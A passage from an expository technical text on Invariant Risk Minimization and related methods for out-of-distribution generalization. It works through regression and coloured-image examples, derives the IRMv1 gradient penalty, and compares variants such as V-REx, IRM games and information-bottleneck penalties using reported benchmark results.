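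Only the regression on $X_1$ alone has the same weight in every environment. It is also by far the least accurate in training, because $X_2$ is a copy of the label with a little noise, while $X_1$ contains no information about the noise in the label. But if $X_2$ can take any value, a rule that uses it can make arbitrarily large errors. With $X_2$ set to one million, the two-input rule for $\sigma^2 = 10$ predicts about 909,000, although the label is rarely more than 10 away from zero. $\hat{Y} = X_1$ is the only linear rule with finite worst-case risk.

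### Why other objectives miss the stable rule

ERM on equal amounts of data from the two environments gives weights of 0.06 on $X_1$ and 0.94 on $X_2$, the same as ERM on a single environment with $\sigma^2 = 15$. These weights predict well while $\sigma^2$ stays large, but when $\sigma^2 = 0.1$ their mean squared error is 0.88, compared with 0.1 for the stable rule.

Training for the worst environment relies on $X_2$ just as heavily. The error of every linear rule grows with $\sigma^2$, so minimising the larger of the two errors gives the best rule for $\sigma^2 = 20$, with a weight of 0.952 on $X_2$. A common refinement subtracts a baseline, such as the variance of the label, from each environment's error so that the noisiest environment does not dominate. Here that gives the best rule for $\sigma^2 = 10$, with a weight of 0.909. Any weighted average of the two training risks gives a weight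 between these two. In the thesis, Arjovsky describes this as interpolating between the training environments, when the problem requires extrapolating beyond them. Interpolation may be enough for some purposes, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends minimising the worst group's risk when the conditions of use resemble a mixture of the training groups.

Domain adaptation adjusts a classifier to a new environment that supplies only unlabelled inputs. Many methods for doing this learn features whose distribution is the same in both environments. $X_1$ fails this criterion because its variance is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The only linear combination of $X_1$ and $X_2$ that meets it has both coefficients equal to zero.

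Matching feature distributions across environments can do harm even when the relationship between inputs and label does not change. Suppose 50% of labels are 1 in one environment and 90% are 1 in another. If the features have the same distribution in both, so do the predictions. A classifier that makes no mistakes in the first environment therefore predicts 1 half of the time in the second. It can be right in at most 60% of cases there, because all of its predictions of 1 could be correct but only a fifth of its predictions of 0 could be. Arjovsky and colleagues, who give this example, put the limit at 20%, which appears to be a mistake.

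Invariant causal prediction also fails on the regression example, because its test requires the residuals to have the same variance in every environment. The residuals from regressing on $X_1$ have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other.

### The two-level objective

What stays the same in the regression example is the best prediction from $X_1$. IRM makes this a constraint on the representation $\Phi$ and the classifier $w$:

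$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{such that} \quad R^e(w \circ \Phi) = \min_{w'} R^e(w' \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e.$$

Here $e$ ranges over the set of training environments, $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}$, and $w \circ \Phi$ means applying $\Phi$ and then $w$. Minimising the sum favours accurate predictions. The constraint requires $w$ to be a best possible classifier for the features $\Phi$ produces in each environment, so retraining $w$ on any one environment would not lower the risk there. A representation that keeps only $X_1$ satisfies the constraint with $w = 1$, but one that keeps both inputs does not, because the best weights differ between the two environments.

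For squared error and cross-entropy, the best classifier outputs the expected label given the features. If $w$ can be any function, the constraint is therefore the same as the invariance condition, which requires this expected label to be the same in every environment.

The problem has two levels because the search for a representation contains another training problem for each environment. Any change to $\Phi$ can change the best classifier in every environment. Lopez-Paz, one of IRM's inventors, says approximations such as IRMv1 are used because the problem is non-convex and computationally hard.

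### From the constraint to a gradient penalty

To derive IRMv1, Arjovsky and colleagues begin by turning the constraint into a penalty:

$$L(\Phi, w) = \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} \Big[ R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda\, D(w, \Phi, e) \Big].$$

$D$ measures how far $w$ is from optimal in environment $e$, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily the objective weighs this distance relative to accuracy. With $\lambda = 0$, the objective is ERM.

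An obvious choice for $D$ is the squared distance between $w$ and the environment's own best classifier, but it behaves badly. Take the representation $\Phi(x) = (x_1, c\,x_2)$, in which $c$ sets how strongly $X_2$ comes through, and the classifier $w = (1, 0)$, which uses only $X_1$. The representation we want has $c = 0$. For any other $c$, the best classifier at $\sigma^2 = 10$ is $(0.091,\ 0.909/c)$, because a smaller $c$ requires a larger weight to undo the shrinking. The squared distance is then

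$$0.826\left(1 + \frac{1}{c^2}\right),$$

which is 1.65 at $c = 1$, about 83 at $c = 0.1$ and about 8,265 at $c = 0.01$. At exactly $c = 0$ it drops to zero, since the second feature has vanished and needs no weight. Gradient descent on this penalty would increase $c$ and move away from the solution. Arjovsky and colleagues found that even strong regularisation of the regression did not cure the problem.

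The trouble comes from inverting a matrix. For squared error, the best linear classifier satisfies the normal equations, $\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\,w = \mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]$, and solving them for $w$ requires the inverse of $\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]$. One can avoid the inverse by measuring how far $w$ is from satisfying the equations:

$$D_{\mathrm{lin}}(w, \Phi, e) = \Big\lVert \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\big]\, w - \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e) Y^e\big] \Big\rVert^2.$$

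In the same example, this equals $c^2\sigma^4$, or $100c^2$ when $\sigma^2 = 10$, and it falls smoothly to zero as $c$ goes to zero. It is zero exactly when $w$ is an optimal linear classifier.

Training could still shrink this penalty towards zero without making the predictor any more invariant. Halving every feature and doubling the classifier's weights leaves all predictions unchanged but cuts $D_{\mathrm{lin}}$ to a quarter, and this rescaling can be repeated. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore fix the classifier and train only the representation. In principle, this doesn't restrict which predictors can be learned, because the representation can absorb any invertible change to the classifier.

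Perhaps surprisingly, a single fixed number is enough as the classifier. Consider a linear predictor with weights $v$, and suppose each environment's risk is convex and differentiable. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that $v$ can arise from a representation with a shared optimal classifier if and only if

$$v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0 \quad \text{for every environment } e.$$

The representation can output the prediction itself, which the classifier multiplies by 1. The left-hand side is then the rate at which the risk changes when all the predictions are scaled together. To test a linear predictor for invariance, one therefore checks whether rescaling its predictions would lower the risk in any environment.

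In the regression example, the weight pairs that satisfy the condition in one environment form an ellipse. The ellipses of the two training environments meet at only two points, the stable rule $(1, 0)$ and the zero rule $(0, 0)$. The zero rule always satisfies the condition because rescaling zero changes nothing, so the objective needs the risk term to reject it. With more inputs, the solution set can have several separate pieces, and the result of training can depend on the starting weights.

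If the loss is half the squared error, $D_{\mathrm{lin}}$ is the squared gradient of the risk with respect to the classifier. Other losses have such a gradient too, which leads to the general form:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\, \big\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w = 1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\rVert^2 \Big]. \tag{IRMv1}$$

In practice, the program multiplies all of the network's outputs by the same dummy variable $w$, fixed at 1, and differentiates each environment's risk with respect to $w$. It then adds the squared derivatives to the loss as a penalty. For a convex loss such as cross-entropy, a derivative of zero means that rescaling the outputs cannot lower that environment's risk, but a nonlinear adjustment still might. Some predictors that depend on colour therefore incur no penalty.

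### The penalty in the two-cue example

With half the squared error as the loss, the derivative for a predictor $f$ is $\mathbb{E}[f^2] - \mathbb{E}[f y]$. The predictor $f = 0.5s$ is half the value of shape. Its square is always 0.25, and its average product with the label is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, so the derivative and the penalty are zero in both training environments.

The best rule that uses colour alone on the pooled data is $f = 0.7c$. Its derivatives are

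$$0.49 - 0.7 \times 0.6 = +0.07 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.49 - 0.7 \times 0.8 = -0.07.$$

Smaller predictions would lower the loss in the environment where colour is less reliable, and larger ones would lower it in the other. The derivatives of the two losses with respect to the weight cancel in the pooled data, so ERM leaves the weight unchanged. IRMv1 squares each derivative before adding them, which gives a penalty of 0.0098.

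Shape has a risk of 0.375 in each environment, 0.75 in total. Colour has risks of 0.325 and 0.185, or 0.51 in total, and its full objective is $0.51 + 0.0098\lambda$. Shape therefore has the lower objective of these two predictors once $\lambda$ passes about 24.

Training can also combine the cues. The table shows the weighted sum of shape and colour that minimises the whole objective at four penalty weights.

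| Penalty weight | Weight on shape | Weight on colour | Summed training risk | Test risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.436 | 0.985 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.505 | 0.646 |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.661 | 0.438 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.375 |

Once $\lambda$ passes about 40, shape has a larger weight than colour and determines the sign of every prediction, so test accuracy jumps from 10% to 75%. Colour's weight shrinks much more slowly and does not reach zero at any finite $\lambda$. The penalty is weak here because colour's correlation with the label differs by only 0.2 between the two environments, and the penalty squares derivatives that are already small. Removing colour almost completely requires a very large $\lambda$, and when the penalty is that strong, the point in training at which it takes effect also matters.

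### Estimating the penalty from mini-batches

Networks usually train on mini-batches, small random samples of the data. The derivative computed on a mini-batch equals the true derivative plus a random error. This error averages to zero over many batches, but its square does not, so squaring each batch's derivative makes the penalty too large on average.

This would penalise shape even though its true penalty is zero. For the predictor $0.5s$, a single example has a derivative of −0.25 if shape agrees with the label and 0.75 if it disagrees. These average to zero, with a variance of 0.1875. The squared derivative from a batch of 100 examples would therefore average about 0.0019, which is a large error compared with colour's true penalty of 0.0049 per environment.

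Arjovsky and colleagues estimate the penalty by multiplying derivatives from two independent mini-batches of the same environment. Their sample code shuffles each environment's examples, then computes one derivative from those in even positions and the other from those in odd positions. The errors in the two derivatives are independent, so their product equals the true penalty on average. The product can be negative at a given step, although the true penalty is never negative.

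### When invariance extends to new environments

Invariance across the training environments does not by itself guarantee good predictions in other environments. In the thesis, Arjovsky splits the problem in two. The first part is to show that low training loss and invariance across all environments are enough for low risk in every environment. Suppose the loss never exceeds $C$, the average training loss is at most $\varepsilon$ at every feature value, and the label's distribution given the features differs by at most $\delta$ between any two environments. Then the risk in every environment is at most $\varepsilon + C\delta$. The second part is to determine when invariance across the training environments implies invariance across all environments.

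Arjovsky and colleagues analyse the linear case. They assume that the label is a weighted sum of some hidden stable variables, plus zero-mean noise independent of those variables. Other hidden variables may correlate with the stable variables and with the noise, in ways that change between environments. The learner observes $d$ inputs that mix all the hidden variables linearly, and some linear map can recover the stable ones. Unlike the corresponding theorem for invariant causal prediction, their result does not require Gaussian data, a causal graph or particular kinds of intervention.

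Let $r$ be the rank of the representation, which is the number of independent features it keeps. If a linear classifier on these features is optimal in every training environment, the resulting predictor is invariant in all environments, provided that there are more than

$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

training environments and that they are sufficiently diverse. With ten inputs, this means more than 19 environments for a representation of rank 1, but only more than seven for one of rank 5.

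The diversity condition, called linear general position, requires each new environment to add information that the others do not contain. In the proof, if a predictor differs from the stable one, each environment yields a vector that the representation must map to zero. A representation of rank $r$ can map only $d - r$ dimensions to zero. Diverse environments yield vectors that span more dimensions than that, so the wrong predictor fails this requirement in at least one of them. Two random halves of a single data set do not help, because both have the same distribution and yield the same vector.

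Arjovsky and colleagues also prove that almost every set of input covariances meets the condition. With limited data, however, environments that barely differ can meet it and still be impossible to distinguish. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic because the required number of environments grows with the number of inputs. In the regression example, the theorem requires more than three environments, but the two ellipses already intersect only at the stable rule and zero.

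The guarantee covers data with an exact invariance, but the IRM objective changes smoothly with the covariances of the data, so nearly invariant data should give a nearly invariant predictor. On such data, a method that relies on hypothesis tests may reject every set of variables.

### Nonlinear representations

Arjovsky and colleagues had no comparable theorem for neural networks in 2019. They expected each environment's penalty to remove one degree of freedom from the set of possible representations, so that enough diverse environments would leave only the invariant representation. But they could not formulate a nonlinear version of the diversity condition and prove that almost all environments satisfy it.

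The thesis proves that if the representation has $q$ adjustable parameters and outputs $p$ features, more than $q/p$ environments are enough, as long as they meet a nonlinear diversity condition. For a network with one million parameters and 100 features, that means more than 10,000 environments. Arjovsky describes the theorem as mostly illustrative, since there is no proof that typical environments meet its condition.

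The theorem also assumes that the family of representations contains the invariant one. If the model is too simple, requiring invariance can remove everything useful. Suppose $Y = X^2$, where $X$ has mean zero and only its variance differs between environments. The only invariant linear rule always predicts zero, although $X$ determines $Y$ exactly.

Two environments can be enough when the problem has more structure. Arjovsky considers problems like Coloured MNIST, in which a hidden cause such as the digit's shape determines a binary label, apart from random flips. The label determines a binary effect such as colour, with a flip rate that depends on the environment. The input is any invertible function of the cause and the effect. For almost every pair of flip rates, the most accurate invariant representation recovers the cause exactly, whatever the network's size.

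According to the theorem, every invariant representation also discards the effect. The product of shape and colour in the two-cue example is an exception. It depends on colour, yet it is invariant because it is unrelated to the label in every environment. The risk term rules it out because it is useless for prediction. The theorem also requires the full distribution of the label given the features to match across environments. IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling the predictor's output would reduce the risk, so the theorem does not guarantee that IRMv1 succeeds with two environments.

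### Invariance and causation

The three equations of the regression example form a **structural equation model**, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and independent noise. An intervention replaces one or more of the equations, which creates a new environment. Arjovsky and colleagues allow any intervention that leaves the label's expected value given its direct causes unchanged and keeps the variance of the label's noise within bounds.

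The thesis proves that three properties of a predictor are equivalent if the environments include every possible intervention on the inputs and the label's own equation stays fixed: being invariant across all environments, depending on exactly the direct causes of the label, and having the lowest possible worst-case risk. The link between invariance and causes follows from environments in which an intervention fixes every input at a chosen value. With the inputs constant, the best prediction is the label's average, which depends only on the values of the direct causes. An invariant predictor must output this average for every choice of values.

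With fewer interventions, an invariant predictor need not be causal. Change the regression example so that the noise in $Y$ always has variance 1 and only the variance of $X_1$ differs between environments. The best rule using both inputs is then

$$\hat{Y} = \tfrac{1}{2} X_1 + \tfrac{1}{2} X_2$$

in every environment. It is invariant, although $X_2$ is an effect of the label. Its mean squared error is 0.5, compared with 1 for the causal rule, so IRM would prefer it. It remains the better rule as long as nothing changes how $X_2$ depends on $Y$. If a later environment held $X_2$ at one million, the prediction would be off by about half a million.

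*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text classification, states the assumption that spurious correlations vary across the training environments while the useful relationships stay the same. Lopez-Paz draws on the philosopher James Woodward, who regards a relationship as causal if it is invariant under some appropriate set of interventions. Woodward adds that a claim of invariance is incomplete unless it specifies the changes it covers.

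A relationship can also be invariant without a clear direction of cause and effect. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature in the same way across experiments but is hard to write as a list of causes and effects.

### The 2019 experiments

Arjovsky and colleagues first tested IRMv1 on eight larger versions of the regression example, with ten dimensions for each input. The versions differed in whether the problem had a hidden common cause, whether the inputs were mixed together, and whether the label's noise varied between environments. They trained on 1,000 samples from three environments. IRMv1 estimated the weights more accurately than ERM and invariant causal prediction in all eight versions, and its errors were usually orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. Invariant causal prediction tended to reject most inputs,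 which kept its errors small on the effects but made them large on the causes.

They then trained networks on Coloured MNIST, with ten runs for each method. The accuracies below are averages over those runs, except in the last row, which gives the theoretical limit for an invariant rule.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
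| Best possible invariant rule | 75% | 75% |

IRM raised test accuracy by about 50 percentage points and lowered training accuracy by about 17. This is strong evidence that the penalty made the network rely much more on shape. The network probably still used colour to some extent, since its accuracy fell by 3.9 points between training and test, compared with only 0.5 for the network trained on grey images.

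Arjovsky and colleagues also checked invariance directly by plotting how often the label was 1 at each value of the network's output. The curves for different environments were closer together for IRM than for ERM, but still diverged at extreme outputs. The researchers suspect there were too few images at those values to estimate small differences. Some curves also had shapes that a linear classifier cannot express, so a penalty that tests for nonlinear adjustments might have improved the result.

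Conditional domain adaptation could in principle do equally well on Coloured MNIST, because it matches the distribution of the features separately for each label, and the mix of digits and the balance of labels are the same in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that it would fail if the mix of digits changed, whereas the invariance condition would still hold for shape.

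## Variants that compare risks, classifiers or information

IRMv1 tests a predictor by how fast each environment's risk changes when all the predictions are scaled by the same factor. Later methods keep IRM's goal but instead compare the risks themselves, train a separate classifier for each environment, or limit how much information the features carry.

### Equal risks

A rule that relies on colour has a lower risk where colour is more reliable. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, therefore penalise differences in risk. Their objective, V-REx, adds the variance of the training risks to their sum:

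$$\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} R^e(f) + \beta\, \mathrm{Var}\big(\{R^e(f)\}_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}}\big).$$

In the two-cue example, take half the squared error as the loss and a rule with weight $w_s$ on shape and $w_c$ on colour. The gap between the two training risks is

$$R^1 - R^2 = 0.2\, w_c \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2} w_s\right).$$

The V-REx penalty is zero when colour has no weight. It is also zero when $w_s = 2$, but then the risk is at least 1.5, four times that of the best rule using shape alone. That rule predicts half the value of shape and has a risk of 0.375 in both environments, while ERM's predictor has risks of 0.269 and 0.167. V-REx thus raises the risk in each environment to make the two equal. Shape gets more weight than colour once $\beta$ passes about 63, and at $\beta = 1{,}000$ the weights are 0.50 for shape and 0.08 for colour.

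The name comes from a related objective, MM-REx, which minimises the largest weighted sum of the training risks:

$$\max_{q}\ \sum_e q_e R^e(f) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_e q_e = 1 \ \text{ and } \ q_e \ge q_{\min}.$$

With $q_{\min} = 0$, this minimises the risk in the worst training environment. Negative weights extrapolate beyond the training environments, because risk is linear in the data distribution. For instance, $2R^1 - R^2$ is the risk in an environment where colour's correlation with the label is $2 \times 0.6 - 0.8 = 0.4$, and $8R^1 - 7R^2$ is the risk in the test environment. At $q_{\min} = -3$, the range includes an environment where colour is unrelated to the label, and the best rule gives colour no weight.

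*Risk Variance Penalization* (2020) argues that V-REx does not follow from this extrapolation argument. But with two environments, MM-REx and V-REx are closely related, since MM-REx penalises the absolute difference between the risks and V-REx penalises its square. Krueger and colleagues preferred V-REx because it trained more stably.

On Coloured MNIST, V-REx reached 68.7% test accuracy, IRM 66.9% and MM-REx 66.1%. These results come from settings tuned with access to the test environment. With settings chosen from the training environments alone, V-REx scored 52.1% and ERM 52.0% on a standard benchmark's version of the problem.

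V-REx has a clearer advantage under covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but their link to the label does not. Krueger and colleagues made three versions of Coloured MNIST in which the training environments also differed in their mix of classes, digits or shades of colour. V-REx beat IRM on all three. They then tried 340 random settings for each version with a strong imbalance. IRM never did better than chance, while V-REx beat chance in only 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of runs on the three versions respectively, so it was also hard to tune.

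### Unequal noise

Equal risks are a poor sign of invariance when some environments are harder than others. In the regression example with the cause $X_1$ and the effect $X_2$, the stable rule $\hat{Y} = X_1$ has mean squared errors of 10 and 20, the variances $\sigma^2$ of the label's noise in the two environments. For a rule with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the mean squared error is

$$\sigma^2\big[(1 - w_1 - w_2)^2 + (1 - w_2)^2\big] + w_2^2.$$

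The risk is the same for both values of $\sigma^2$ only if the bracket is zero, which requires $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 1$. The only linear rule with equal risks is therefore $\hat{Y} = X_2$, which uses only the spurious feature. V-REx moves towards this rule as $\beta$ grows. The same could happen with images if one environment had more smudged digits, because a shape rule would make more mistakes there even though the meaning of each shape was unchanged.

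Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that V-REx did poorly on the regression tasks of Arjovsky and colleagues in which label noise varied between environments, while IRM did well. Their theory excludes such cases by assuming equal noise. Under that assumption, they prove that equal risks are enough to recover the causal weights of a linear causal model if the environments fix each input at three different values. The risk is a quadratic function of the fixed value, so it can be equal at three values only if it is constant.

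### A game between environments

Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, return to the original two-level constraint. They give each of the $n$ training environments its own classifier $w^e$ and predict with the average of all of them. Training lowers each environment's risk by adjusting only that environment's classifier:

$$w^e \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}}\ R^e\!\left(\tfrac{1}{n}\Big[\bar{w} + \sum_{q \ne e} w^q\Big] \circ \Phi\right) \quad \text{for every } e.$$

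A set of classifiers that meets all these conditions is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which the environments are the players, meaning that no environment can gain by changing only its own classifier.

The equilibria give exactly the invariant predictors of IRM if sums and multiples of allowed classifiers are also allowed. Setting one of the $n$ classifiers to $n w'$ minus the sum of the others turns the average into any desired $w'$. At equilibrium, no such change lowers any environment's risk, so the average is already optimal in all of them. Unlike the theory behind IRMv1, this result covers nonlinear classifiers. But it concerns only the training environments, and Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* that it does not guarantee good predictions in new ones.

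In the two-cue example, a representation that keeps only shape gives an equilibrium immediately, because the best weight is 0.5 in both environments. A representation that keeps only colour has no equilibrium, because the best average weight is 0.6 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second. If both classifiers start with weight 0.7 on colour, the first moves to 0.5, which brings the average to 0.6, and the second then moves to 1.1, which brings it to 0.8. The next two moves are to 0.1 and 1.5. The average keeps alternating between 0.6 and 0.8 while the separate weights move further apart.

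Limiting the weights stops the drift but does not remove colour. If the weights must lie between −1 and 1, the classifiers settle at 0.2 and 1, which average 0.6. Ahuja and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists for bounded linear classifiers, but it is guaranteed to be invariant only if every weight lies strictly inside its limits.

Their networks oscillated too. On Coloured Fashion MNIST, which has items of clothing instead of digits, accuracy switched between about 88%, when the average classifier followed colour, and about 75%, when it hardly used colour. The researchers stopped training in the low-accuracy state, using a threshold they chose by looking at the accuracy curve. The good results therefore depend on this stopping rule as well as on the game.

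The game's main measured gain was consistency across ten runs. On Coloured MNIST, the game with a fixed representation reached 59.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, while IRM reached 62.8% with a standard deviation of 9.6. On Coloured Fashion MNIST, the version that also trained the representation reached 70.2%, compared with 55.3% for IRM.

### Features that carry all the information about the label

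In Coloured MNIST, colour is copied from the final label, after the random flips. It therefore adds information about the label that shape lacks. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call an invariant feature like this shape **partially informative**. It is **fully informative** if the rest of the input adds nothing about the label once the feature is known:

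$$Y^e \perp X^e \mid \Phi^*(X^e) \quad \text{for every } e,$$

where $\Phi^*$ extracts the invariant feature. They argue that most data labelled by people are of this kind, because someone who labels a photograph "cow" looks at the animal. A blurred photograph, which may force the person to guess from the background, is an exception.

Invariance alone does not determine which classifier to choose in such problems. Suppose that in the two-cue example the label always equals shape, and colour is a copy of shape with errors in 20% of cases in one environment and 10% in the other. Given both cues, the expected label equals shape in every environment, so a representation that keeps both satisfies the invariance condition. Any rule $w_s s + w_c c$ with $w_s > |w_c|$ classifies every training example correctly, and adding more environments of the same kind would not rule out any of these rules.

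The choice matters if colour later takes a value outside its training range. The rule $s + 0.5c$ has the right sign whenever $c$ is $\pm 1$, but at $s = 1$ and $c = -3$ it outputs −0.5, which has the wrong sign. Regression avoids the problem because the output has to match the label's value, and $s + 0.5c$ gives 1.5 or 0.5 where the label is 1.

Ahuja and colleagues also prove that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee success if the invariant features themselves can take values not seen in training and a gap separates the two classes in the training data. Many boundaries fit inside the gap, and the training data do not determine which of them produced the labels.

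To remove the redundant cue, they draw on the **information bottleneck** principle, which is to prefer the most compressed representation that still predicts the label. They measure compression by entropy, the average number of bits needed to record the features. In the changed example, the entropy is 1 bit for shape alone and 1.61 bits for shape and colour together. Shape alone has the lowest entropy of the representations that predict the label perfectly.

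In the original two-cue example, compression is not enough. Colour and shape need 1 bit each, and colour predicts better, so the invariance condition has to rule colour out. The researchers combine the two ideas in one objective:

$$\sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \big\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w=1} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\rVert^2 + \gamma\, \mathrm{Var}(\Phi) \Big].$$

The entropy of the output is hard to optimise, so the method minimises the output's variance instead. A Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given variance, so lowering the variance lowers an upper bound on the entropy.

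When the average output is zero, the variance equals the average squared output, which spectral decoupling also penalises. As with that method, the learned rule still follows colour on the original two-cue example if $\lambda = 0$. With an unlimited $\lambda$, the only candidates are the rule that outputs half the value of shape and the zero rule, and the zero rule is optimal for any $\gamma$ above 0.5.

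When shape is fully informative, the variance penalty speeds up the removal of colour. Nagarajan and colleagues showed that gradient descent on plain ERM removes colour very slowly. In a setting where colour matches shape 90% of the time, Ahuja and colleagues prove that the penalty reduces colour's weight to 0.1% of shape's by a time when plain ERM still leaves it at 9% or more.

Their experiments separate the two penalties, and the table gives test accuracy. The ten-digit task has no label noise, so shape is fully informative about the label. Terra Incognita is Beery and colleagues' collection of camera-trap images, and COCO consists of everyday photographs.

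| Benchmark | ERM | ERM with variance penalty | IRM | IRM with variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST, ten digits | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Coloured MNIST, original | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| Terra Incognita | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| COCO | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

The results mostly agree with the theory. The invariance penalty made the difference on the original Coloured MNIST, and the variance penalty did so on the ten-digit task. On the two photograph collections, however, the variance penalty worked better without IRM. Combining the penalties is therefore a hedge for someone who doesn't know which case applies, but it can perform worse than the variance penalty alone.

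*Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) penalises the entropy of the features given the label instead. This raised accuracy on the ten-digit task from 71.8% to 85.7%. On the original Coloured MNIST, with settings chosen from the training environments, the method reached 17.5%, and IRM did no better. The method's proof assumes that the invariant feature has lower entropy given the label than the spurious one. This assumption fails in the two-cue example, where the entropy given the label is 0.81 bits for shape and 0.61 bits for colour.

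### Recovering hidden causes

Lu and colleagues wanted a guarantee for nonlinear representations in new environments. Instead of adding a penalty, their method works in three phases:

1. Train a generative model, which learns hidden variables from which it can reconstruct the images, using the label and the environment as extra inputs.
2. Test pairs of hidden variables to find the direct causes of the label. Two causes of the same effect become more dependent on each other once the effect is known.
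3. Train a classifier on the causes alone. For a new image, search for the hidden values that best reproduce it.

With unlimited data, the first phase provably recovers the true hidden variables up to their order and a simple transformation of each. The method then predicts optimally in every environment that satisfies its causal assumptions.

In the two-cue example, shape is the only cause, so there is no second cause to pair it with, and the test in the second phase finds nothing. The researchers consider a single cause unlikely in practice and treat that case separately. With the ten hidden variables they used for Coloured MNIST, the proof also requires at least 21 distinct combinations of label and environment, but the training data contain four.

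The guarantee therefore does not explain the method's good result on Coloured MNIST. The method scored 68.8%, compared with 62.8% for IRM and 71.4% for ERM on grey images. On VLCS, which combines photographs from four collections, it scored 81.8%, compared with 78.1% for IRM and 77.4% for ERM.

*Invariant Feature Extraction Through Conditional Independence and the Optimal Transport Barycenter Problem* (Bounos, Groisman and colleagues, 2025) uses recorded confounders or related variables instead of discovering hidden ones. It gives an exact formula for the features when all the variables are Gaussian.

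### Total variation and a learned penalty weight

Total variation measures how much a function changes over its whole domain. Engineers use it to remove noise from images while keeping sharp edges. In 2024, Lai and Wang showed that, under some conditions, the IRMv1 penalty is a total-variation term built from squared gradients. They proposed a version with absolute values, which preserves sharp changes better in image restoration:

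$$\min_\Phi\ \mathbb{E}_w\big[R(w \circ \Phi)\big] + \lambda \Big(\mathbb{E}_w\big[\,|\nabla_w R(w \circ \Phi)|\,\big]\Big)^2.$$

If the expectation is an average over environments, both versions give the rule $0.7c$ in the two-cue example a penalty of 0.0049, since its derivatives are $+0.07$ and $-0.07$. For $0.6c$, the derivatives are 0 and −0.12, and the penalty is 0.0072 under the squared version and 0.0036 under the absolute version. The absolute version gives a smaller penalty when one environment accounts for most of the violation. Shape has a penalty of zero under both.

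Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, learn $\lambda$ with a second network, which takes the parameters of the representation as input and outputs the penalty weight. Training adjusts this network to increase the penalty, and the representation to decrease the whole objective. In the two-cue example, any rule with a positive penalty would drive $\lambda$ to the limit the second network allows, which favours shape. This removes the need to choose $\lambda$ by hand, although the limit and the learning rates still matter. Learning $\lambda$ cannot help against a spurious rule whose penalty is already zero.

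Wang and colleagues compared the absolute-value version with and without the learned weight, using ten runs each. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise smiles in celebrity photographs, average accuracy rose from 77.5% to 79.5%. In the worst test environment, accuracy rose from 63.9% to 66.4% on Landcover, a satellite data set, and from 80.5% to 82.0% on Adult, a census data set. These gains are about one to two standard deviations. The comparison did not include ERM, so the demonstrated improvement is only over other invariance methods.

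### Extrapolating the gradient penalty

*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) starts from a weakness of IRMv1 in large networks. If the summed training risk is at most $\delta$, the squared derivative that IRMv1 penalises is at most $2L\delta$ in every environment, where $L$ limits how quickly the derivative can change. A network that memorises its training images can make $\delta$ tiny whichever cue it uses, so the penalty almost disappears.

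Their remedy applies the idea behind risk extrapolation to the penalty. The IRMv1 penalty averages the derivatives and then squares the result, so it is not linear in the data distribution. They square each example's derivative first:

$$J^e(\Phi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big|\nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, \ell(w \cdot \Phi(X^e), Y^e)\big|^2\Big].$$

One version of the method, mm-IRMv1, penalises the largest weighted sum of these terms, with negative weights allowed as in MM-REx. The other, v-IRMv1, penalises their sum and their variance across environments.

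For half the value of shape, $J$ is 0.1875 in both training environments. For $0.7c$, it is 0.32 in the first and 0.18 in the second, so the variance term penalises colour. But shape's penalty is no longer zero, because squaring before averaging also counts the random flips in the label. A large penalty weight will therefore shrink even a correct predictor towards zero. Unequal noise is also a problem. In the regression example, $J$ is 100 and 400 for the stable rule, compared with 23 and 43 for copying $X_2$.

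Yoshida and Slavakis tested mm-IRMv1 on a regression task with very similar training environments. In one setting, it cut the error in the causal weights from 0.80 to 0.22. With the most similar pair of environments, it cut the error from 1.42 to 1.01, but setting every weight to zero would have given an error of 1.

v-IRMv1 was the better version on images. It raised test accuracy from 64.7% to 68.1% on Coloured MNIST and from 74.3% to 74.8% on Coloured Fashion MNIST. On PACS, which mixes photographs with paintings, cartoons and sketches, it raised accuracy from 75.5% to 75.9%, still below ERM's 76.7%. It made no difference on VLCS.

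## Comparing gradients and curvature across environments

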